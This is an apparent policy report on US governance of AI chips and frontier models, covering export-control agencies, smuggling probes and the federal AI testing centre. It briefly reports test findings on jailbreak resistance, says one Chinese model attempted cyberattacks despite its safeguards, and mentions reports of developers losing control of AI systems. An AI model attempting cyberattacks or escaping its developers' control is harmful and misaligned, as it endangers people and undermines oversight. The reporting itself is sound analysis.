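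A company that wants to export a controlled item applies to the bureau, which checks the parties against its watch lists and refers most applications to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. Each department recommends approving the application, denying it or returning it without action. If they disagree, the case goes to a committee chaired by a Commerce official. A department that objects to the chair's decision can appeal to a panel of assistant secretaries, then to cabinet secretaries and finally to the president.

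Commerce has an advantage because it controls the paperwork. Officials in the other departments told GAO that they could not easily see everything the bureau knew about foreign buyers, and that they sometimes recommended denial just to trigger the dispute process and get the information. Defense officials also listed seven licences from which they said the bureau had removed conditions the committee had already agreed. The bureau acknowledged doing so in five cases and said those conditions were redundant or did not apply.

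The Commerce Department, which houses the bureau, exists largely to promote American business. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* provides $590 million for the International Trade Administration, which helps American firms sell abroad, and $414.2 million for the bureau. The secretary of commerce is responsible for both. The arrangement resembles the old Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, except that other departments can object to a licence before the bureau issues it.

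### More money for agents, fewer people to issue licences

The bureau's budget roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024 and has grown faster since.

| Fiscal year | Budget |
|---|---|
| 2013 | about $93 million |
| 2024 | about $190 million |
| 2025 | $191 million |
| 2026, president's request | $303 million |
| 2026, enacted | $235 million |
| 2027, president's request | $450 million |
| 2027, House bill | $450 million |
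| 2027, Senate committee bill | $414.2 million |

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027*, a stopgap bill, would keep funding for Commerce programmes at the 2026 rate until Congress agrees on a full-year figure.

The bureau grew from 403 funded positions in 2013 to 585 in 2024, but Export Administration, the unit that reviews licences, grew only from 217 to 218. Of the 182 new posts, 104 went to an office that protects the supply chain for communications technology. Export Administration processed 24,782 applications in 2013 and 37,943 in 2023, so its workload rose from about 114 applications per post to about 174. GAO found that the bureau's whole budget grew by 52 percent after inflation, while the Foundation for American Innovation's *Spreadsheets vs. Smugglers* described funding for core activities as essentially flat. Both can be right, because much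 of the new money paid for new tasks.

Think tanks and advocacy groups pressed for more funding for the bureau. Gregory Allen, a co-author of a report on the bureau, said in Axios (2022) that its workload had increased "massively" in three to five years. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, lobbied for the 2026 increase, according to MacKenzie's article for the group, *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*. In April 2026 the group urged the appropriations committees to grant the whole 2027 request, arguing that smugglers had moved billions of dollars' worth of AI chips into China (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). These groups do not depend on the bureau for money or jobs. They are a rare outside constituency that defends an agency mainly because it wants the agency's rules to work.

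The department's leaders instead pointed to fines when they asked for more enforcement staff. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Under Secretary Kessler, who runs the bureau, testified in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026) that its penalties had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. He said the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger" and asked to expand it from 299 positions to 669. The fines go to the Treasury, so they don't fund the bureau the way fees fund the NRC. But an agency that justifies its budget by its fines has a reason to pursue solvent firms that will settle before shell companies that will disappear without paying. Applied Materials, for example, agreed to pay $252 million.

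When GAO asked for the analysis behind the bureau's staffing estimates, the bureau did not supply the model it said it had used. This resembles the situation Niskanen describes, in which a sponsor cannot check a bureau head's estimate of what he needs. Congress nevertheless gave the bureau much less funding than the president wanted in 2026, as Miller and Moe would expect of a sponsor that decides last.

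While the department asked for more agents, it was losing licensing staff. In spring 2026 a Bloomberg investigation, republished in Transport Topics as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, found that the bureau had lost 101 employees, or 19 percent, since 2024. That left about 430, slightly more than the 403 posts it had in 2013. Export Administration had lost nearly a fifth of its staff, and ten of its twelve most senior roles had changed hands. Most of the 2026 increase was for enforcement, so it could not replace the lost licensing staff.

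The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade body, complained that its members waited an average of 76 days for licences to ship to allied countries in the first half of 2025. The average for all licences in fiscal 2023 was 38 days, but the two figures cover different sets of exports, so waits may not have doubled. Bloomberg's sources said that the bureau processed about 25 percent fewer licences in 2025, which a person familiar with its operations blamed on a 43-day government shutdown and a 15 percent fall in applications. Several sources said that Kessler, unlike his predecessors, insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, and that he told frustrated companies to call him. Companies that can get licences by calling the under secretary have less need of a well-staffed office and so less reason to defend it.

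### Chip controls from 2022 to 2025

In October 2022 the bureau began to require licences for selling China the most advanced AI chips and the tools to make them. The strategy came from the White House. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said weeks earlier that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. The bureau's engineers and lawyers had to turn that goal into numbers that an exporter could check.

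The most important number is total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The 2022 rule applied only to chips that scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing performance and could also exchange data with other chips above a certain speed. Nvidia therefore slowed the connections and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023 the bureau dropped the test of connection speed and extended the licence requirement to dozens more countries through which chips might reach China. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores about 2,400. Each revision depended on staff who understood chips well enough to see how the previous version had failed. In these years the bureau had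 real influence over the controls, though within a strategy that others had set.

In January 2025, days before Biden left office, the bureau issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy chips fairly freely, China and other arms-embargoed countries could buy almost none, and most of the rest faced national caps equivalent to about 50,000 H100s through 2027. The rule also controlled exports of the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most powerful models, if their developers kept the weights private.

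Chipmakers and some allied governments objected to the rule. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the bureau announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The staff who had worked on it could not defend it against their new political leaders. The rule stayed on the books but went unenforced for eighteen months, although no court or legislature had acted on it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the resulting uncertainty over which of the rule's provisions still applied.

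### Licences for a share of the revenue

In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell even the H20 to China. In July it reversed itself during trade talks with Beijing. House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025) protested that the administration was using the controls as "a bargaining chip" and reminded Lutnick that the statute exists to protect national security and foreign policy. Lutnick defended the sales on television by saying that China was getting only Nvidia's fourth-best chip.

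In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales in return for licences. On 8 December Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which by the bureau's measure is nearly seven times as powerful as the H20, if the government received 25 percent. Members of the Senate Banking Committee wrote to Lutnick that the decision came hours after the Justice Department announced a crackdown on a network smuggling the same chips (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). The network had exported at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Gabe Amo.

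Both deals raised a legal problem, because the 2018 Act forbids the government to charge a fee for considering an export licence and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In January 2026 Trump worked around these limits by putting a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, and those bound for China must pass through the United States for testing, so the government can collect its share as an import duty.

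In April, Lutnick told senators that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, Roll Call reported. But US records show approvals for more than 879,000 AI chips for China, according to an EconoTimes report linked from the outlet's page *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

The president made these decisions, and the bureau's leaders carried them out. But Kessler has also lost a policy of his own. In the autumn of 2025 he championed a rule that extended trade restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. According to Bloomberg's sources, career staff had warned him that it would be hard to administer, though the person familiar with the bureau's operations disputed this. China cited the rule when it restricted exports of rare earth magnets, which American factories need, and Trump soon suspended it as part of a one-year truce. The more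 a foreign government wants an export control removed, the more a president can get for giving it up, so a bureau that makes its rules more effective may also make them more likely to be traded away.

### Investigators who turned to the FBI

The strongest sign of resistance came from the bureau's investigators. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (December 2026) reported that investigators were so frustrated with interference from Lutnick and others that they began passing cases to the FBI. Dozens of inquiries into suspected transfers of Nvidia chips to China had almost stopped in 2025. A former official quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026) said, "Cases died inside Commerce."

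The best-known case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that investigators suspected of routing Nvidia chips to China. According to a joint statement by the Justice and Commerce departments (Department of Justice, 2026), the bureau opened the case in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and the bureau's agents inspected Megaspeed's premises with Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

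*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a less flattering version that unnamed officials gave The New York Times. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) sets out the allegations and the replies. In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel emailed the investigators and said that Kessler had given the company permission to contact them. The investigators declined a meeting and forwarded the emails, and within hours Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Commerce later paused its work at the Justice Department's request. The department denies wrongdoing, and no charges are public. In both accounts, the case left Commerce. A transfer to criminal prosecutors can also be a normal sign that a case is serious.

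If the insiders are right, the investigators behaved like Downs's zealots, who are loyal to a policy, rather than his advocates, who are loyal to an organisation. They gave work to a rival agency, which a budget-maximising official would not do, because they thought the rule was more likely to be enforced there. The bureau's budget was rising at the time, but the extra money had not made its leaders keener to enforce the rule. The investigators could take the work elsewhere only because the FBI could also pursue smugglers.

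Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the chip controls have worked. The Justice Department counts seventeen defendants in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, which could reflect vigorous enforcement, widespread smuggling or both. In November a group of senators cited estimates that China's frontier models trail America's by six to nine months, EconoTimes reported, but nobody knows how large the gap would be if China had been able to buy every chip it wanted.

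### The rule that Treasury wrote

Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could still rent time on them in data centres abroad, because the bureau's licences covered moving chips but not using them remotely. On 16 November 2026 the bureau filed an interim rule to close this loophole, and it took effect three days later. Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides companies based in arms-embargoed countries or Macau with more than 12 million TPP of computing power. That is about 760 H200 chips at 15,800 TPP each, a modest cluster by frontier developers' standards. Operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading the work over several linked data centres.

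The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for customers headquartered in the United States. Data centres that already serve the restricted companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. The bureau skipped the usual period for public comment before a rule takes effect, as the 2018 Act allows, according to Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Jensen Huang had stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive days earlier, after reports about his relationship with a Megaspeed executive. Committees in both chambers of Congress were demanding answers.

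The rule was a win for people who had wanted tighter controls, but the bureau cannot claim much credit. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Two days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said of the Megaspeed affair that "Commerce has the pen". Agencies rarely announce that someone else wrote their regulations. The wording may have been meant to shift responsibility to Treasury, but either way the bureau had lost control of its critical task, at least for this rule.

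### Anthropic's two models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had announced three days earlier. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. In October an article in the legal publication Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, called the result a "de facto" licensing system for AI models.

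The argument does not depend on a formal permit. In June 2026 Trump had also signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for the government to examine top models before release. A developer that has watched a competitor lose its best products overnight has good reason to treat a voluntary request as mandatory. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. But Congress has never passed a law requiring a licence to release a model, so there are no published approval criteria, no deadline for a decision and no right of appeal.

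Export law gives the government unusual freedom. The bureau can tell a single company by letter that it needs an export licence, as it did with Nvidia for the H20 chip, without publishing a general rule. The 2018 Act exempts the bureau's decisions from most of the ordinary law on rulemaking and judicial review, so a company can challenge them on little besides constitutional grounds. An export control can also amount to a domestic ban, because sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen inside the United States legally counts as an export. A company that cannot tell which of its customers are foreign citizens may have to withdraw the product from all of them.

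The administration rejects the description. The June order disclaims any licensing requirement, and in the administration's view the framework is voluntary and the action against Anthropic was an ordinary use of powers that Congress had granted. The 2018 Act does tell the government to control emerging technologies essential to national security, and a model that can find and exploit software flaws is a plausible example. The withdrawal also lasted only nineteen days. But export controls exist to keep technology from foreign buyers, and Congress did not clearly debate in 2018 whether the government could use them to decide if Americans can have a product. For years the bureau had also treated the remote use of software as a service that needed no licence.

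It is unclear whether the bureau's career staff proposed the June action or only carried it out. Kessler did not mention the action in his prepared testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee a month later, although the hearing's title included the phrase "AI Arms Race". He described hundreds of new posts for export agents and some for engineers who would assess licences, but none for judging AI models. In November the bureau formally removed its classification for model weights along with most of the Diffusion Rule. The government has therefore shown that it can stop a model's release, while abolishing the one published rule on model exports. No programme, staff or body of compliance work has developed around this power, so there is no constituency to keep it in use or to insist that officials use it consistently.

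### From weapons parts to lumber

The bureau's work once centred on goods that could help another country build weapons. It took over export licences for many firearms from the State Department in 2020. Its communications technology office now enforces a ban on Chinese and Russian software in new passenger cars, and Kessler expects to consider similar rules for other industries. The bureau also investigates whether imports threaten national security under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law. It has opened more than a dozen such investigations in Trump's second term, and he has imposed tariffs on steel, copper, medicines, cars and lumber, among other goods. The government also uses a tariff under this law to collect its share of chip sales to China.

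Presidents and Congress, rather than the bureau's own officials, initiated most of these tasks, but new tasks do bring money. In the Office of Management and Budget's *Budget of the U.S. Government for Fiscal Year 2027*, the White House justified the largest investment in the bureau's history partly by citing the bureau's tariff investigations. Kessler asked for $20 million more for those investigations and $11.7 million more for engineers and other experts to support licensing and enforcement.

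The tariff work also gives the bureau allies, such as steelmakers, who have no stake in AI chips. They may help the bureau survive, much as providing tsunami warnings helps the test ban organisation in Vienna, but they have no reason to defend the chip controls. The Commerce Department, which includes the bureau, also has a financial interest in approving chip sales, because it judges whether a sale endangers the country and collects money if the sale goes ahead. The FAA never received a percentage of Boeing's sales, even when it had a duty to promote aviation.

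Legislators of both parties have tried to protect licensing from these pressures. In March 2026 Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Lutnick to pause licences for Nvidia's advanced chips bound for China and Southeast Asia. They argued that the bureau could no longer rely on assurances from executives with "a financial stake in the outcome", according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Export Licenses Must Be Paused, Senators Tell Lutnick* (2026). In June Republican Kevin Cramer and Democrat Andy Kim introduced a bill to set up technical advisory committees on chips, AI and other technologies. Members would sign non-disclosure agreements and serve for three years, according to Bennet's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security* (2026). The committees would give the bureau expert advice while it rebuilds its staff, but they could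 not overrule a president.

A bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026 would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, as it already can with major arms sales. Congress has never blocked an arms sale this way, because the president can veto its resolutions.

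## The US government's AI testing centre

The Commerce Department has a small centre whose staff test frontier AI models when the developers agree, but it has no power to stop a release. Another part of the department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, can force a company to withdraw a model, but its leaders have not asked Congress for staff to judge models. The centre has had three names in three years, and no Act of Congress created it. In 2026 it lost two directors between April and July, and White House officials told it to stop publishing its reports on models. Yet it has continued after the policy that produced it ended, and companies, campaigners and legislators of both parties have asked the government to give it more money.

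### Three names

President Joe Biden's administration announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, during an international AI safety summit in Britain. It put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency whose scientists develop measurements and technical standards. NIST mostly writes voluntary guidance, and firms tend to trust it because it does not regulate them. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to their major new models before and after release. By the end of that year, the institute and its British counterpart had published test results for a model from each company.

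Commerce had set up the institute under NIST's existing powers, so it stayed open when President Donald Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI on his first day back in office. But a commerce secretary could close it as easily as one had set it up. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left in February 2025. News reports that month said NIST planned to dismiss hundreds of probationary employees, a serious threat to the institute because many of its staff were recent hires. By June, the trade publication CIO Dive was reporting concern that proposed cuts and the loss of key staff had weakened NIST.

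That month Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A NIST presentation (2025) described it as industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported that Lutnick had already told an audience "we're not going to regulate it". The centre's new duties included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. It thus had to test products for danger and also promote them abroad, a mild form of the dual mandate that Congress ended in nuclear energy in 1974.

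In September 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. The centre then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The wording of its duties changed, but the duties themselves hardly did.

David Lewis would count this as one surviving agency, since its location and main functions have not changed. His estimates would put it at high risk of being abolished, because the executive had created it without a statute, the presidency had passed to the other party, and from 2025 one party held both the White House and Congress. The new name probably helped it survive, since it let the administration keep the staff and the agreements with developers while disowning the purpose Biden had given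 it.

### How the centre tests models

The centre signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads the government's unclassified tests of their models. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it focuses on risks that testers can demonstrate, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign models for security flaws and hidden malicious behaviour. It needs no agreement to examine those with published weights, because anyone can download them.

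In July 2026, NIST (2026) published the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The centre rates models on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model rated 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1, or about a 91 percent chance. The centre can use these ratings to plot the best American and Chinese models on one chart and show how the gap between them changes.

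The centre also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards, and the model seemed better than other Chinese downloadable models at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model do what its developer has forbidden. But the centre tested only prompt-based attacks, and it warned that people who run the model on their own computers can get around its safeguards anyway.

According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the centre has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models. But neither AI companies nor other federal officials are legally required to listen to it. Like the centre, the National Transportation Safety Board cannot issue rules, but it publishes what it finds and is independent, which the centre has never been.

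### Ten million dollars

For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement and "up to" $10 million on the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. The centre therefore has a spending cap but, unlike NIST's AI research, no guaranteed minimum. The $10 million cap, the same figure Congress set in 2024, is about half of 1 percent of NIST's $1.85 billion budget. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, put the centre's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

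The centre's budget is widely considered too small. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put it at $15 million, which may include money from elsewhere in NIST. The think tank estimated that the centre needed at least $84 million a year to carry out the tasks in the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said it needed close to $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, also told lawmakers that the centre would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

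The centre's $10 million a year limits how many people can have a stake in it. If each employee cost $300,000 a year in pay and overheads, the money would cover 33 people and leave nothing for computing. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency also had $10 million a year in the early 1970s, when that sum was worth more than seven times as much as it is today, and the agency still had too few dependants to save it.

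### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre, but he was out four days after starting. The department said it had decided on somebody else (Mitchell (2026), *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Transformer attributed the decision to the White House. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to Lutnick that many people blamed Burns's removal on the administration's hostility to Anthropic (Khanna (2026)). The administration had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier that year, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

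The replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then worked at the research non-profit MITRE, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. He resigned in July, the department confirmed to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). Khanna cited press reports that the White House had forced him out too. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has since been the centre's acting director.

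Raman has a $1.85 billion agency to defend, and the centre accounts for half of 1 percent of it. Fighting the White House over the centre could put the rest of the agency at risk. The centre therefore has nobody at the top whose career depends on its growth.

### The June order and the halt to publication

Trump signed an executive order on frontier models on 2 June 2026. It called for a framework that would let developers volunteer a model for government testing up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

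The centre was already testing models before release, but the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* put other agencies in charge. It directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified way to measure models' hacking abilities and decide how capable a model must be to fall under the framework. They must consult officials including the secretary of commerce, acting through the director of NIST. BGR found that the secretary's role was added late. The director of the NSA decides when developers and researchers may see the assessments.

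A week later, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the Journal's report. At the time, officials were growing more worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing.

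The pause is defensible, because a detailed report on how well a model hacks could tell criminals which model to use and show foreign governments what American testers can detect. But the centre has no power over developers, so its influence depends mainly on people outside the government seeing that its tests are good. The agencies Daniel Carpenter studied built their reputations through work that farmers, doctors and legislators could judge for themselves. If the centre's findings stay inside the government, only a few officials can judge them, and those officials can also order the centre to keep quiet.

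The halt was not complete. In July the centre published the GLM-5.2 assessment and a joint test, with the British institute, of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. The test found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. By early December NIST had also announced guidance on handling incidents during training and testing, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people perform a task, open for comment until 22 February 2027. These publications cover Chinese models and general methods, not the new American models that the June order was about. Khanna complained that even the assessments of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, which the AI Action Plan had told the centre to study.

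The government has been just as secretive about the framework. Officials finished it in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for records and reached an agreement with the government in September. But in November Cairncross's office declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The centre plays some part in the framework, but without the documents outsiders cannot tell whether it runs tests, advises the agencies that do, or only receives the results.

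### Reporting to the White House

Also in September, after alarming reports of developers losing control of AI systems, Trump asked the leading companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. He announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and dealings with industry. Two months later, his administration had not said how it would check whether companies were keeping to the pact. The centre would be an obvious choice to do this, since it already has staff who can test models and agreements with the developers.

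In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to a report by The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The Information also reported that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions.

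Some people think the move could help the centre, because being close to the president could give it prominence and perhaps more money. The decisions that matter most for frontier models now involve the White House, the Treasury and the intelligence agencies, which can easily overlook a small unit within a standards agency. Critics worry that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that the hope was for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to make policy that best serves the public.

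So far the evidence supports the critics. Since Lutnick's invitation in about April, the centre has lost two directors and much of its freedom to publish, and in November the Associated Press still put its budget at $10 million. Cairncross, one of the two officials due to supervise the three staff, was also among those who ordered the halt. Closeness to the president is also hard to keep. The director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had a legal right to it, but the agency still closed.

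An informal arrangement leaves few records, so if a finding changes between the test and the final report, Congress may be unable to learn who changed it. If the centre formally stays where it is, officials may also avoid the 2026 spending law's limits on how agencies could reorganise their activities.

### Who wants the centre, and what they want from it

Developers have supported the centre from early on. In October 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic were among dozens of companies and non-profits that asked Congress to give the institute a basis in law. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade body, asked for resources for the centre in 2025 and welcomed the emphasis on voluntary testing. In early June 2026, days before news of the publication halt, OpenAI called on the government to strengthen the centre.

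The companies have good reasons to want a tester that cannot regulate them. The government knows things about weapons that the companies do not, and a federal test may reassure their customers at little cost. They gained another reason in June 2026, when Commerce forced Anthropic to withdraw two models at a few hours' notice. They would presumably rather deal with engineers they know than receive an unexplained order. But they might stop supporting the centre if it could block a release.

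Advocacy groups want a stronger centre. When it was renamed, Brad Carson, who runs the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said lawmakers should ensure it had "sufficient resources and authority" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). In April 2026 the group and 25 other organisations, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Carnegie Mellon University and the software company Workday, asked House appropriators in a letter for more money for NIST and the centre (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They stressed American competitiveness and did not ask for new powers, which probably made it easier for companies to sign.

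In Congress, supporters from both parties point to the centre's work on China. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios two weeks after news of the halt and asked them to let the centre publish where possible. He supported the NSA's role but argued that the centre's reports on security flaws in the Chinese DeepSeek models had helped American businesses avoid them (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Khanna made a similar case from the left in his letter. Five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner, were more concerned about American models. In August they asked which agencies decide whether a model is too dangerous, and argued that a rigorous process requires legislation (Office of Senator Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

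The centre's work on China wins allies without worrying any American company. It also appears to be the public work that the June halt disrupted least. The centre could therefore keep its supporters in Congress while publishing nothing about the models most Americans use.

### A bill with an end date

In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write the centre into statute. The centre currently exists only by executive decision. The bill would also give it a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The comparison below uses the text offered in committee, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026).

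| | The centre in late 2026 | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Commerce Department decision | Statute that expires after five years |
| Director | Acting director, who also runs NIST | Permanent director chosen through the commerce secretary, with no fixed term |
| Money | Up to $10 million in 2026 | $20 million a year authorised through 2032 |
| Publishing evaluations | Public reports on models paused in June | Director's choice |
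| Access to the White House | Informal reporting | Seat in White House discussions of AI policy, and a right to send findings to the National Security Council |
| Power to regulate | None | None |

The $20 million is an authorisation, which permits Congress to spend the money but does not provide it. Appropriators would still decide the amount each year and could give less. Obernolte called the figure "insufficient" but withdrew his amendment to raise it to $100 million because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher figure but did not want it to endanger the bill. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap of 15 on technical experts the centre could hire outside the usual rules, at up to the vice president's salary.

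Under the bill, the centre would need a developer's consent to publish information the developer had shared, and no level of government could use that information to regulate the developer's related activities. These protections would encourage companies to be frank. But if a developer privately told the centre about a dangerous ability, officials who wanted to restrict the model might have to find evidence elsewhere.

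A statute would normally make the centre much harder to close, but the expiry date weakens that protection. After five years, the centre's supporters would need a majority to renew its statute, whereas opponents of an ordinary statutory agency need a majority to abolish it. The bill also lacks the protections from political control, such as fixed terms for leaders, that were associated with longer survival in Lewis's data. A future White House could still dismiss a director in four days and find a successor who chose not to publish.

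The bill had not become law by early December 2026. It will lapse if both chambers do not pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to start again in a House run by Democrats. The unanimous vote suggests it could still pass there. A broader draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, may be a greater threat because it would both codify the centre and override many state AI laws. Few people object to the centre itself, but many legislators would fight to protect state laws.

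### Patrons without a constituency

The centre's staff have shown little sign of fighting for it. The only known resistance is that some have spoken anonymously to reporters, in some cases after they had already left. By contrast, engineers at the Federal Aviation Administration sent their managers a written dissent through their unions, and export investigators took cases to the FBI. The centre's experts could probably earn far more at the companies whose models they test, so they have less to lose by quitting than a reactor inspector with thirty years in one specialism. Some may stay because they believe in the work, like the officials Anthony Downs called zealots, but they may leave once they decide that nobody uses their results.

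The centre's patrons would not lose much either if it closed. Developers could turn to the private evaluators they already use, the White House could rely on the NSA, and Congress could ask another agency to compare American and Chinese models. Nobody needs the centre's approval to sell anything, so it does not yet have a lasting bureaucratic constituency like the airlines that cannot fly uncertified aircraft or the utilities that cannot run unlicensed reactors.

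One of the centre's smaller agreements could give companies and procurement officials a stake in its survival. According to NIST, the centre will support evaluations when federal agencies buy AI through USAi, a service run by the General Services Administration, the government's main purchasing office. If agencies could buy only models that the centre had tested, companies that wanted federal contracts would need its tests to be prompt and credible, and procurement officials would depend on it. For now, the centre only supports the evaluations, and no law requires agencies to wait for the results.

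## AI oversight bodies in Britain, the European Union and the American states

Britain's AI Security Institute does much the same work as the American testing centre, and it too has no statutory basis and no power to stop a release. But it has a far larger budget, and people who built it have gone on to run much of the British government's AI policy. The European Union started with a law that lets officials fine developers and order models off the market. California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws, which rely respectively on an emergency agency, a financial regulator and private auditors.

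### How Britain's institute has lasted

Britain's AI Safety Institute survived a change of governing party, two changes of prime minister and the breakup of its parent department in under three years. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set it up in November 2023, and Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, and not on bias or free speech. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the department that housed the institute and moved it to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government, according to *Machinery of Government changes* (Cabinet Office, 2026).

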